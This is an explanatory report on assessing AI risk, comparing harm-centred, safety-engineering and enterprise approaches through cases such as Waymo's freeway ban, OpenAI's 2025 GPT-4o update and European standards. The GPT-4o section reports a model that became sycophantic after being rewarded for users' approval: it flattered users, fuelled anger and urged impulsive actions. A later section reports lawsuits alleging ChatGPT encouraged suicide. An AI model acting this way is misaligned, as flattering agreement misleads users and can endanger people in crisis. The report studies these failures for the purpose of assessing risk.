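Many insurers began by trying to avoid covering AI risks. In November 2025, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley were asking American regulators for permission to exclude these risks from corporate policies, as The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* reported. CSIS quotes Berkley's proposed wording, which would bar claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. More than 60 insurers filed for exclusions in 2026, and by April state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. An insurer that gets permission may not use it, and AIG has said it has no current plans to apply its exclusion.

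In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, an American firm unrelated to the standards body ISO, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The first removes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (which includes defamation) from a company's general liability policy. The second removes only personal and advertising injury, and the third removes bodily injury and property damage from product cover (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). Whether the pharmacy's ordinary policy pays for bad medical advice therefore depends on which exclusion, if any, its insurer attaches. In July 2026 nobody knew how widely insurers would use the exclusions.

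Insurers have good reason to be cautious, because AI errors can produce many claims at once. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a badly calibrated inspection camera that passes an entire faulty production run. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 pharmacies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a year. It expects to pay $10 million. If the claims are independent, the chance of more than 20 claims is below 1 in 500. If all the pharmacies use the same model and one defect would cause all the claims together, there is a 1% chance of a $1 billion bill, which could bankrupt the insurer even though the expected payout is the same.

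An exclusion puts the risk back on the pharmacy without making the assistant any safer. The pharmacy might then shut the assistant down, which would stop the injuries it causes, or keep running it uninsured. Adding a filter would not restore the pharmacy's cover. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) quotes John Doyle, chief executive of the large insurance broker Marsh, warning that sweeping exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty".

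Other insurers have started selling cover for AI. Some British insurers are writing it explicitly into their main commercial policies, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*. The policies differ in what they cover. Business Quarter's *Beazley expands cyber cover for AI failures* (2026) describes cover for alleged breaches of regulations and for earnings lost when a company has to shut an AI system down. That would protect the pharmacy's income but wouldn't pay an injured customer's claim.

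A policy that the American insurer Cowbell launched in November 2026 fits the pharmacy better. It may cover claims for bodily injury linked to reliance on an AI system's output, according to *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026). It may also cover the cost of correcting unsafe answers and notifying the people who received them, which could directly prevent an injury if a customer is told before taking the ibuprofen. Before offering cover, Cowbell considers how a business monitors its AI tools, how much authority the tools have and what controls govern them.

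This is close to what the OECD essay recommends. Munich Re does something similar, insuring the performance of a mortgage-screening tool that it has evaluated itself. Some insurers will therefore look at safeguards before they cover AI, but Cowbell's policy is too new for anyone to know whether its clients injure fewer people. The market is also small. CSIS estimates that specialist AI insurers will cover at most $25–50 million per client, which is plenty for the pharmacy but little for a large developer.

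OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of insurance cover and, like Anthropic, has explored setting up a "captive", an insurance company that it would own. A developer insured by its own captive still retains the risk unless the captive buys insurance from someone else, although managers might call this arrangement risk sharing.

### Safer design for general-purpose models

The pharmacy can restrict its assistant to fixed replies because it needs the assistant for only one job. The developer of the underlying model can't do the same, since other customers want the model to discuss medicine. Controlling what the model learns is the closest a developer can get to safer design.

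Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to reduce models' medical ability by filtering medical material out of the training data. Removing individual tokens (words or parts of words) was more effective than removing whole documents, and the method worked better on larger models. Their largest filtered model was about as good at medicine as an unfiltered one trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power.

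This is encouraging for hazards that come from a model's knowledge, such as instructions for making a biological weapon. A model with less medical knowledge, however, may still answer the question about ibuprofen and be wrong more often, so the developer would also have to train it to decline. Rathi and Radford found that filtered models could still learn to behave as intended in the field where their knowledge was limited, but such a model might miss an emergency that a customer described.

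Ziosi and colleagues list further difficulties with filtering training data, including its cost, the filters' mistakes and the number of languages on the internet. Early evidence suggests that filtering can keep a model from learning complex knowledge, such as science, but not from picking up simpler tendencies, such as toxic language. Engineers therefore can't assume, as they can with a kettle, that a design change will be more dependable than a guard added later.

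Developers can also train a finished model to refuse medical questions or try to make it "unlearn" information. Both change the model itself, as a safer design would, but users can often get around them with a clever prompt or undo them with extra training, so they are more like a removable guard. One public competition collected over 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies.

Safety then depends largely on filters and monitoring around the model. The pharmacy's filter would catch 18,000 of the 20,000 medicine questions. If it also flagged 2% of the other 980,000 chats by mistake, pharmacists would receive 19,600 questions about parcels and refunds. A less sensitive filter would save them time but let more dangerous answers through. Monitoring prevents an injury only if somebody acts on it soon enough. A pharmacist who reviews chats every Friday may find Monday's dangerous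 answer after the customer has taken the tablets.

Terms of use are weaker still. If the developer forbids medical use, the clause warns the pharmacy and lets the developer blame the pharmacy if it ignores the warning. The pharmacy's terms can do the same to its customers. An assessor should count such a clause as mitigation only if there is evidence that it leads fewer people to follow dangerous advice.

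## A robotaxi and a chatbot assessed three ways

The pharmacy, the supermarket and the hospital ward are invented, so their assessors had every figure they needed. Assessors of real systems have only the figures that exist. Waymo's robotaxis and OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT both have unusually long public records. Waymo is owned by Alphabet, Google's parent company.

### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for these cars, against 3.77 for people driving in the same areas. Over the whole distance, that is about 182 injury crashes instead of the roughly 1,023 human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. For crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, the reduction was 95%, or about 3 crashes instead of 58.

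The robotaxi count comes from reports that operators must file with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA. Waymo includes any crash that reportedly injured someone, inside or outside the car, whoever was at fault. It calculates the human rate from police records and mileage in the same counties, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human rate to allow for them. This is a national estimate, and the true share may differ from city to city, but even without the correction the human rate would be about 2.56 (3.77 × 0.68) and the reduction would still be about 74%.

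| Area | Driverless miles | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers' | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All | 271.3 million | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

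The human crash rate varies much more between cities than Waymo's does, so the overall reduction depends on where Waymo operates. If Waymo had driven only in Phoenix and Los Angeles, with the same crash rates, the reduction would have been about 68%.

According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a large reduction, with 68% fewer crashes of the kind police record over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Austin was the exception, with a higher crash rate than for human drivers. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Waymo's later figure for Austin, because the institute counted a broader class of crashes and its data ended in 2024, when Waymo had probably driven few miles there.

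Waymo acknowledges several limits. The comparison covers only surface streets, because the cars have driven too few freeway miles. It combines many versions of the software and cannot adjust for the time of day. The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, since nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Waymo also has too few miles to compare fatal crashes separately. Its total mileage is close to the 275 million miles in RAND's calculation, but that figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths.

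The data are still strong evidence that the robotaxis injure fewer people on these streets than average drivers would. Waymo decides whether its cars are safe enough before it releases each version of the software, using a safety case rather than these data.

### The freeway ban

In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter describes two events in November 2026. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

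On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The DMV cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" from "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrections (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The restriction covers Waymo's permits for both deployment and driverless testing (MyNewsLA, 2026, *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*).

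Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May over problems in construction zones. In June it filed a federal recall report that described more than a dozen cases of its vehicles entering closed freeway work zones. It resumed the rides later in the year.

Waymo says the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions, and calls the episodes "largely isolated incidents". After the ban, it also stopped freeway rides in other states. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, reports that the company had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas. Rides on city streets continued. Before it allows Waymo back on freeways, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. As of mid-November, it had not set a date for a decision.

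Someone who counted only injuries would see nothing wrong on Route 101, because an incursion without a collision doesn't add to the crash figures. Waymo's comparison would have left out a freeway collision anyway. The 82% reduction is therefore compatible with the ban.

A safety engineer would already call it a hazardous situation when a car moves through a lane where people may be working on foot. Even 15 incursions without an injury would show, with 95% confidence, only that the chance of injury per incursion is below about 18%.

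Waymo's risk managers would see a loss that had already happened, because the company could no longer sell freeway rides in any of the five areas. The supermarket's hiring tool harmed other people far more than it harmed the chain, but Waymo lost business over an incident that injured nobody.

A defender of Waymo could object that if robotaxis are also much safer than human drivers on freeways, the ban could do more harm than the incursions would have, by moving passengers into ordinary cars. Waymo cites a RAND study which found that introducing driverless cars when they are only slightly better than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting for much better ones. That is a good argument for letting the cars stay on city streets, as the DMV did, but it is weaker for freeways because nobody has shown that the cars are safer than human drivers there.

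### Three assessments of the robotaxis

The three approaches might lead to these assessments of Waymo's freeway service:

| | Harm-centred view | Safety engineering | Enterprise risk management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss considered | Injuries to passengers, other road users and road workers; delays to emergency services | Injury to anyone on or beside the road | Permits, freeway income, public trust, expansion into new cities |
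| Cause | The service exposes road crews who never chose to use it | A car doesn't recognise a closed lane, or recognises it too late | Repeated incidents cost the company the regulator's confidence |
| Likelihood | 0.67 injury crashes per million miles on city streets, unknown on freeways | Incursions per 1,000 closures that the cars meet | High after the pause in May |
| Acceptable level | Fewer injuries than human drivers cause, and no added danger for road crews | A maximum incursion rate, fixed before the service starts | The longest suspension the company can afford |
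| Response | Consult road crews and publish incursions as well as crashes | Keep the cars off freeways until they pass tests on varied closures | Pause in every state, work with the DMV, expand more slowly |

Before the freeway service began, any of these assessors could have thought of construction zones. Road works are common, and crews move them faster than anyone can update a map. An engineer who sorted driving scenarios as ISO 21448 requires would have included closures with missing cones, poor lighting or a worker waving traffic through. An assessor who started from the people affected would have talked to road crews, who might have offered to send Waymo the times and places of closures. A risk manager could have noted that the DMV can restrict a permit without waiting for a crash.

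The police traffic break is harder to foresee. An engineer could easily list "a police car with flashing lights" and forget that officers sometimes give orders by the way they drive. An STPA team that drew the police as controllers of traffic would have been more likely to find this case.

By June, identifying the hazard took no foresight, because Waymo had described more than a dozen incursions in its recall report. The important question then was whether the correction had worked, which could be judged by incursions per closure but not by crashes per million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than one closure in 5,000, Waymo would need about 15,000 closures in a row without an incursion, many of them on test tracks or in simulation.

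An assessor could not have been sure beforehand that the correction would fall short or that a bystander would film the car on Interstate 280, and could not have relied on the three cars on Route 101 hitting nobody.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

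The company traced the change to the way it trained the model. During training, the model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and the model becomes more likely to produce replies with high scores. The update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and users sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them. With invented scores, the effect might look like this:

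| Reply | Main signal | Users' thumbs | Total with weights of 80% and 20% | Total with weights of 50% each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 8 | 5 | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Flattering | 5 | 9 | 5.8 | 7.0 |

In the last column, the flattering reply scores higher, although neither signal has changed. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had looked beneficial individually had together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

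The company had checked the update in several ways before launch:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the new version |
| Safety tests that could block a launch | Dealt mostly with malicious users |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said the model "felt" slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the launch process |

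OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's published guidelines for its models discouraged it. The expert testers didn't name it as a problem, and some worried more about the model's tone and style. Managers gave more weight to good test results than to a few people's unease, which OpenAI later called "the wrong call". A larger trial would not have helped, because it would only have measured more precisely how much users like agreeable replies. In its first statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

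By Sunday 27 April, two days after the release was complete, OpenAI could see from early use that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. Its stated safety concerns were mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour, but it reported no injuries. OpenAI withdrew the update because of a hazard, much as the DMV closed the freeways to Waymo.

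OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy and promised that problems with a model's behaviour or personality could block a launch even when user trials look good. This will sometimes delay a harmless update because a tester had a vague doubt. Such delays seem reasonable when an update reaches hundreds of millions of people within two days.

### People at risk and people harmed

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many people talk to ChatGPT during a crisis. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.15% of the people who use it in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Dawn's *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT* (2025) multiplied the first share by the 800 million weekly users of the time:

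0.0015 × 800 million = 1.2 million people a week

The number of users has since grown. IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives a figure of 1.2 billion weekly users in November 2026, citing OpenAI's Adam Fry. If the share were still 0.15%, that would be 1.8 million people, but OpenAI's estimate of the share is more than a year old, and the company warned that it might change significantly.

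These figures count people at risk, not people whom ChatGPT harmed. Someone who tells a chatbot about suicidal plans may have had them for months. The 0.15% includes that person whether the conversation made things worse, made no difference, or persuaded them to call a crisis line.

The estimate may also miscount the people at risk. OpenAI compares its detection method to a medical test for a rare disease, which can flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose 1,000 in every million users are planning suicide, and the method finds 800 of them and wrongly flags 700 others. It would flag 1,500 people, or 0.15%, but almost half of the flags would be wrong, and it would miss 200 people in danger.

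OpenAI also estimated that an update to GPT-5, a later model, cut unsatisfactory replies about suicide and self-harm by 65% in real use. On a set of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations, an automated grader judged 91% of the new model's replies satisfactory, up from 77%. Multiplying the remaining 9% by 1.8 million people would not give a sound estimate of bad replies per week, because OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty and states that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. Clinicians who reviewed replies agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable.

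### The lawsuits

Families and state governments allege that ChatGPT has caused deaths and other injuries. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes how the attorneys general of eight US states filed separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Florida had sued in June. The eight states accuse OpenAI of claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. They also cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that the company tried to manipulate users and make them dependent.

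Private plaintiffs have filed many more suits, and a judge in San Francisco is handling 33 of them together. One plaintiff is Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died by suicide in April 2026. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* reports that Habib believes conversations with ChatGPT convinced Mathias that a character like his was bound to suffer. According to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), the suit alleges that the chatbot did not end the conversation or alert emergency services when Mathias expressed suicidal thoughts. Carroll's *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (2026) describes another case, in which a man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking.

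The courts have yet to test these allegations. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would protect the company from the stricter rules of product liability. The families argue that it is a product and that putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety was a design defect. The suits are also poor evidence about the April 2025 update, which was in use for less than a week. The conversations described in the Habib case, for example, took place about a year after OpenAI withdrew it.

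### Three assessments of ChatGPT

These assessments cover the sycophantic update and, more broadly, ChatGPT's use by people in distress:

| | Harm-centred view | Safety engineering | Enterprise risk management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss considered | Suicide and self-harm, reinforced delusions, dependence on the chatbot, effects on families | Injury to a user or someone else after a dangerous reply | Lost trust and legal costs, set against the gain if users enjoy the update |
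| Cause | People in crisis confide in a product that others use for homework | The reward for users' approval outweighs the reward for sound replies, and no test detects it | Managers judge a launch by short-term approval |
| Likelihood | About 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning; how many the chatbot harms is unknown | 9% unsatisfactory replies on hard tests of GPT-5; unknown for the April 2025 update | Dozens of private suits and nine state suits by late 2026, with unknown outcomes |
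| Acceptable level | No agreed limit | A maximum rate of dangerous replies, above which nobody may launch | Legal and reputational costs that the company can bear |
| Response | Involve clinicians and families, direct people to crisis lines, study what happens to users | Restore the old version, rebalance the rewards, test for sycophancy | Restore the old version, change the launch rules, contest the suits |

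An engineer could have predicted the basic problem before April 2025, because rewarding a model for users' approval can teach it to agree with them. The obvious precaution was to test for sycophancy and set a limit above which the launch could be blocked. STPA might also have exposed a weakness in the launch procedure, since expert testers could report a concern but no rule required managers to resolve it.

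An assessor who took the harm-centred view would have asked who was confiding in the chatbot, and about what. OpenAI writes that it had not made deeply personal advice a primary focus, and that such use was less common a year earlier. A survey of users or a sample of conversations in early 2025 could have shown that this use was growing. The assessor would then have had reason to test the update on people who were lonely, angry or delusional, whereas the user trial measured what users in general preferred.

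Enterprise risk management could have favored or opposed the update, depending on the objective. If the objective was satisfied users, the update looked like an opportunity, and the trial confirmed it. If the objective was a model that followed OpenAI's own guidelines, a manager could have noticed that nobody was measuring sycophancy. OpenAI could have foreseen lawsuits of this kind, since a company that gives personal advice to hundreds of millions of people can expect some of them to sue, but it could not have foreseen how many.

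Nobody could easily have known in advance that several changes, each of which passed its own test, would combine so badly. OpenAI could have found the problem by testing the finished model for sycophancy, but not by reviewing the changes one at a time.

### Counting crashes and tracing harm

Waymo's cars have a single task, so the DMV could remove the part that worried it and leave the rest. OpenAI couldn't do this with the April update and had to withdraw all of it, including any improvements to memory and fresh data. The company also can't simply keep ChatGPT out of personal matters, because a conversation about schoolwork can turn into one about despair. Mathias Habib had first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and photo captions.

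The evidence differs as well. A crash happens at a known time and place, the operator must report it, and Waymo knows how many miles its cars have driven. Police records provide a human crash rate for comparison. People can still dispute how to correct for unreported crashes, but no plausible correction would account for the whole difference between 182 crashes and 1,023.

A suicide that follows months of conversations with ChatGPT may also follow an illness, a bereavement or trouble at school. It is unclear what to compare the chatbot with, because without it one person might have called a friend and another might have told nobody. If 2% of the 1.8 million people at risk would need hospital treatment for self-harm within a year without a chatbot, and using one raised this to 2.1%, 1,800 more people would need treatment. If using one instead lowered the rate to 1.9%, 1,800 fewer would, but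 OpenAI's published figures would look the same in both cases.

To detect a difference that small, researchers would need to follow more than 300,000 at-risk people who use the chatbot and as many who do not. They could hardly assign people in crisis to either group at random. If they compared people who chose to use ChatGPT with people who did not, they could not easily tell whether the chatbot had made its users worse or people who were already worse had turned to it.

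## Standards that combine the three approaches

An organisation that assessed each of its AI systems in all three ways, as in the cases of Waymo and ChatGPT, would have three sets of findings that might not agree. Standards bodies have tried to combine more than one approach in a single procedure. ISO and IEC took a system for managing an organisation's own risks and added an assessment of harm to other people. The European Union extended the product safety method to cover fundamental rights. The supermarket's hiring tool could fall under both procedures, because EU law treats AI for recruitment as high-risk.

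### Two assessments in ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, duties, procedures and records with which an organisation controls the AI it develops or uses. Outside auditors can certify an organisation against it. The standard's definition of risk is close to the one in ISO 31000. Managers first look for anything that could help or hinder the organisation's AI objectives. They then consider what each risk could do to individuals and society as well as to the organisation.

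The organisation must also carry out an AI system impact assessment, which covers what a system could do to individuals, groups and societies. The assessment starts from the people affected, as one under the AI RMF does. The assessors consider the setting in which people will use the system and document the results. The organisation must then consider those results in its risk assessment.

ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) explains how to do an impact assessment. Assessors describe the system's intended uses and foreseeable misuse, its data and model, and where it will operate. They list the people it may affect, the benefits and harms for each group, and the measures that could change those benefits and harms. They also decide in advance what should trigger a new assessment, such as retraining the model. The standard is guidance, so an auditor who certifies a company against ISO/IEC 42001 checks that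 the company has assessed impacts but cannot require this method.

ISO/IEC 42001 would require the supermarket's managers to assess the applicants' losses, whereas ISO/IEC 23894 would only advise them to consider those losses.

### How a finding gets lost

The two assessments have different subjects, so someone has to translate the results of one into the terms of the other. For the hiring tool, the transfer might go like this:

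| Stage | What the staff record | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | The tool rejects 2,000 capable people a year, many of them with career breaks | Assessors interview recruiters and new employees but nobody whom the tool rejected |
| Handover to risk managers | "Applicants may sue for discrimination" | The number of people drops out |
| Risk analysis | A 5% chance of a $4 million claim | The applicants' $6 million in lost wages is not a cost to the chain |
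| Comparison with the criteria | $0.2 million, below the $0.5 million threshold | The board never sees the finding |
| Review a year later | No claims so far | The supplier has retrained the model, and nobody has repeated the impact assessment |

The managers could do most of this in good faith. They did consider the impact assessment, since the lawsuit listed in their register came from it.

Readers can't infer the harm to people from the register, either. Suppose a new version of the tool wrongly rejects 4,000 people, which doubles their losses to $12 million. At the same time, the chain changes its application terms to make claims harder, and its share of the losses falls from 1/30 to 1/60. The chain's expected cost is still $0.2 million, so the entry in the register doesn't change.

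The risk managers may also fail to pass information to the impact assessors. If they hear that the tool's supplier may go bankrupt, they will record the cost of finding another one, but they may see no reason to tell the impact assessors. The assessors need to know because, for the applicants, a bankruptcy would mean that the supplier's yearly check stops while the tool keeps running.

The chain could avoid much of this by recording the number of wrongful rejections in the register next to the expected cost. The register would show 2,000 against a limit of 200, and the chain would refer the tool to the board if either figure exceeded its limit. ISO/IEC 42001 allows such a rule but does not require it.

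### Risk in the EU AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 defines risk by how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. The European Commission's slides *Risk management logic of the AI Act and related standards* (2024) note that this definition matches Guide 51 and contrast it with definitions based on the effect of uncertainty, which can be positive. A chance that the hiring tool fills vacancies faster than planned is therefore a risk under ISO 31000 but not under the Act.

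The formula comes from safety engineering, but the Act applies it to a wider range of harm. Providers of high-risk systems (the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name) must manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The Act doesn't define "harm" or "hazard", but according to the European Commission, both have standard meanings in EU product law, close to those in Guide 51. Those meanings fit physical dangers, such as a faulty lift, better than violations of rights, such as an unfair rejection.

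The EU AI Act sets general requirements and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. If a provider follows a harmonised standard that the EU has listed in its Official Journal, authorities presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers unless they prove otherwise.

The Commission prefers to use international standards for this purpose where it can, but in 2024 its science service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), explained why the existing ones were unsuitable. The JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* found that international work tended to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, whereas the Act is about risks to individuals. ISO/IEC standards also often deal with the organisation, when the Act needs standards for the product. Documents that contain only guidance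 were also unsuitable because a provider can't show that it has complied with a recommendation, and this reason alone would rule out ISO/IEC 23894.

The JRC's criticism is fair as a description of where those standards start, but it fits ISO/IEC 42001 less well because that standard requires an assessment of impacts on people. ISO/IEC 42005, published a year later, gave companies more help with that assessment. But neither standard sets requirements that a particular hiring tool must meet before anyone may sell it. The European Commission has since given a similar reason for not relying on ISO/IEC 42001, saying that the standard's goals and definitions don't match the quality management system the Act requires.

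JTC 21, the European committee on AI standards, decided to write its own risk management standard. A newsletter from the European Trade Union Confederation, ETUC (2024), reported that the committee declined to develop it jointly with ISO and IEC because of "the specificities of the European context".

### From hazard to harm in prEN 18228

The committee's draft, *AI Risk Management* (prEN 18228, May 2026), comes from CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC. It is based on "product-safety-focused risk management" and is mainly for providers, so its duties would fall more on the hiring tool's supplier than on the supermarket.

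The supplier would trace each harm through four stages: a hazard, a risk scenario, a hazardous situation and the harm itself. This resembles the medical device standard ISO 14971, in which a sequence of events leads from a hazard to a hazardous situation. The draft has an annex of examples, but the hospital's dose assistant and the hiring tool can illustrate the chain here:

| Stage | Dose assistant | Hiring tool |
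|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The assistant uses the latest kidney test, however old | The model treats a career break as a lack of experience |
| Risk scenario | A patient's kidneys fail overnight, before the next test | A customer sets the tool to reject low scorers automatically, and a woman applies after three years of caring for a parent |
| Hazardous situation | The doctor sees a dose that is too high and no warning | The tool scores the application and no recruiter reads it |
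| Harm | Poisoning by the antibiotic | Unequal treatment of a capable applicant |

The last cell would not count as harm under Guide 51. The draft therefore changes the definition, according to the sample text on iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* page. Harm now means injury or damage to people's health, or "interference" with fundamental rights. Damage to property or the environment now counts only when it can affect people's health or rights. A delivery robot that crushes an empty parked car has done harm under Guide 51 but probably not under the draft, unless the damage interferes with the owner's right to property.

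An interference impairs the protection that a right provides, even if nobody loses anything. The drafters give the example of someone who gets access to another person's private information without consent. That person's privacy has suffered even if nothing else happens and they never find out. An applicant who doesn't know that software rejected them can therefore be harmed under the draft, although such an applicant probably costs the supermarket nothing.

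This definition is awkward to use in a formula based on probability. Suppose the hiring tool collects every applicant's social media posts without asking. The interference happens every time, so its probability is 1 and the size of the risk depends entirely on its severity. An engineer can often reduce the risk of a scald or an overdose by making the event rarer, but here the supplier can only stop collecting the posts, collect fewer of them or ask for consent.

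Severity is also harder to judge for rights. The drafters don't require a number, and they distinguish absolute rights from "qualified" ones, which the law may limit. Since the draft's definition of harm doesn't exclude lawful interference, a supplier would apparently have to record a justified limit on privacy as a harm and then decide whether the risk is acceptable. An annex deals with these questions. Its headings, listed by DIN, the German standards body, include who has the legal duty to respect a right and how to assess the extent of an interference.

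Laws against discrimination bind private employers, so the supplier can't dismiss unequal treatment as a matter for the state. But some other rights bind only public authorities, which could create a gap in risk assessments. A company that sells software to the police might be tempted to leave those rights out of its own assessment, although the police have to respect them.

### Controls and limits in the draft

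The draft includes an order of risk controls, which the Act also requires. According to the European Commission, the Act's order is safer design, then protective measures, then information and training, like the order in Guide 51. The hiring tool's supplier would first change how the model treats career breaks. If some bias remained, the supplier could have the software send applications with career breaks to a recruiter. It would also tell the supermarket not to reject applicants on the score alone.

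The draft is less strict about acceptable risk. It requires providers to set objective criteria for judging whether a risk is acceptable, but it "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Suppose 10,000 women and 10,000 equally qualified men apply through the tool. If one supplier allows a gap of one percentage point in shortlisting rates, up to 100 fewer women than men could reach the shortlist, compared with up to 500 fewer if a rival allows five points. Both suppliers might conform to the standard if they can support their criteria with evidence.

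This resembles ISO 31000, where the organisation chooses its own criteria, but the drafters also adopt Guide 51's idea that a risk is acceptable in light of "the current values of society". The rival could therefore hardly defend its five-point limit by citing its profits. The drafters also recommend consulting the people affected, or organisations that represent them, when setting the criteria. The Act requires providers to test against metrics and thresholds they have defined beforehand, so the rival can't measure a gap of 4.8 points and then set the limit at five.

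A single European limit would be hard to set because the standard covers systems as different as hiring tools and medical software. The JRC accepted that a general standard may be unable to set accuracy thresholds for every high-risk system. Standards for individual fields could set them later. Until then, how strict a supplier's limit is will depend on the assessor or authority that checks it.

The draft's scope also includes the sentence "This document is not intended for managing risk faced by organizations." It therefore doesn't cover the chance that a regulator fines the supplier. The draft discusses enterprise risk management in an annex on ISO 31000, but keeps that field's meaning of "risk" out of its own definitions. It separates the two kinds of risk more cleanly than ISO/IEC 42001, under which the same managers may handle both.

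Passing findings on is still a problem, because the supplier knows how the model treats career breaks, while the supermarket knows who applies and what happens to them. The Act also requires some deployers (organisations that use a high-risk system) to assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before they use it. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* describes a draft questionnaire for them. The duty falls mainly on public bodies and private companies that provide public services, so the city would have to assess its housing model, but the supermarket would probably not have to assess its hiring tool. Its applicants would then depend on the supplier's assessment and on what the supplier chose to ask its customers.

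### The enquiry and the new deadlines

The draft has been going through an enquiry since May 2026, in which national standards bodies collect comments and vote. In Finland, people could comment until 9 July, according to the national standards body, SFS (2026). The German comment period ran from 11 September to 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) page. CEN and CENELEC had apparently not announced a result by early December.

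The enquiry may also be the last chance to vote on the text. A formal vote normally follows, but CEN and CENELEC have allowed an exception for the AI standards, described in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If the enquiry is positive, they can skip the formal vote, and the committee then deals with the comments in the next version. Someone who objected in July that the criteria for rights were too loose might therefore see the same criteria in the published standard.

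The committee's working methods have also drawn criticism. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more transparency in the drafting of these standards, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Transparency matters more for prEN 18228 than for a standard on plugs, because the drafters of prEN 18228 decide what counts as harm to a person's rights.

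Late standards have already changed the law. The Commission wanted them by April 2025 and then by August 2025, and CEN and CENELEC missed both dates. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. A timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026, gives the missing standards as one reason for the new dates:

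| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that other EU safety laws cover | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Only one harmonised standard, EN 18286 on quality management, was ready by October. It is the European alternative to ISO/IEC 42001. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication on 30 July. It took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation.

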